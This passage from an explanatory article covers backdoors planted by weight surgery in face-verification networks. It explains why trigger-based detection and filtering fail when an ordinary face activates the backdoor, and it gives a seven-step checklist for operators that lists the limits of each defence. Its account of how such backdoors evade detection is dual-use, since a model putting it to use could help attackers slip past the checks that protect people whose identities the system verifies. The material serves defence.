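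None of this helps against a backdoor that an ordinary face activates. A photo of a shattered man contains no added trigger, so checking it with five models finds nothing, and noise meant to cancel a trigger has no effect on the backdoor. Adding hats and sunglasses to other people's photos doesn't reveal that he is the target either. Zehavi and colleagues therefore expect defences that reconstruct, remove or filter triggers to fail against weight surgery.

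Even for backdoors with triggers, many detection methods don't suit face verification. Some need a classifier's fixed list of classes, which an embedding network lacks. If a trigger works only for one impostor and one victim, a search may have to cover every pair of identities, which Unnervik and colleagues consider impractical beyond a few thousand people. None of the ten earlier detection methods they compare had been evaluated on an open-set task.

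### A checklist for the operator

1. Get the network from its original publisher and check the hash. This can't show that the publisher's own file is clean.
2. If someone has fine-tuned the network, compare it with the original layer by layer and check the rank of the last layer. A full rank doesn't rule out weight surgery, and neither comparison can reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.
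3. When training a network, limit the images per identity and prune the identities it learns fastest. This can't show whether anyone changed the weights afterwards.
4. Measure error rates for each person on the exact version that will run. The results say nothing about people who aren't in the test, or about triggers that aren't in the photos.
5. Compare the decisions of two networks with different origins. Disagreement can't show which network is wrong, and agreement can't rule out a backdoor from shared training data.
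6. Compare the last layer with an earlier one. This can't show that the earlier layer is sound, and it is less reliable for look-alikes.
7. Have a person review the alarms and keep a log of who causes them. The log can't show how many attacks caused no alarm.
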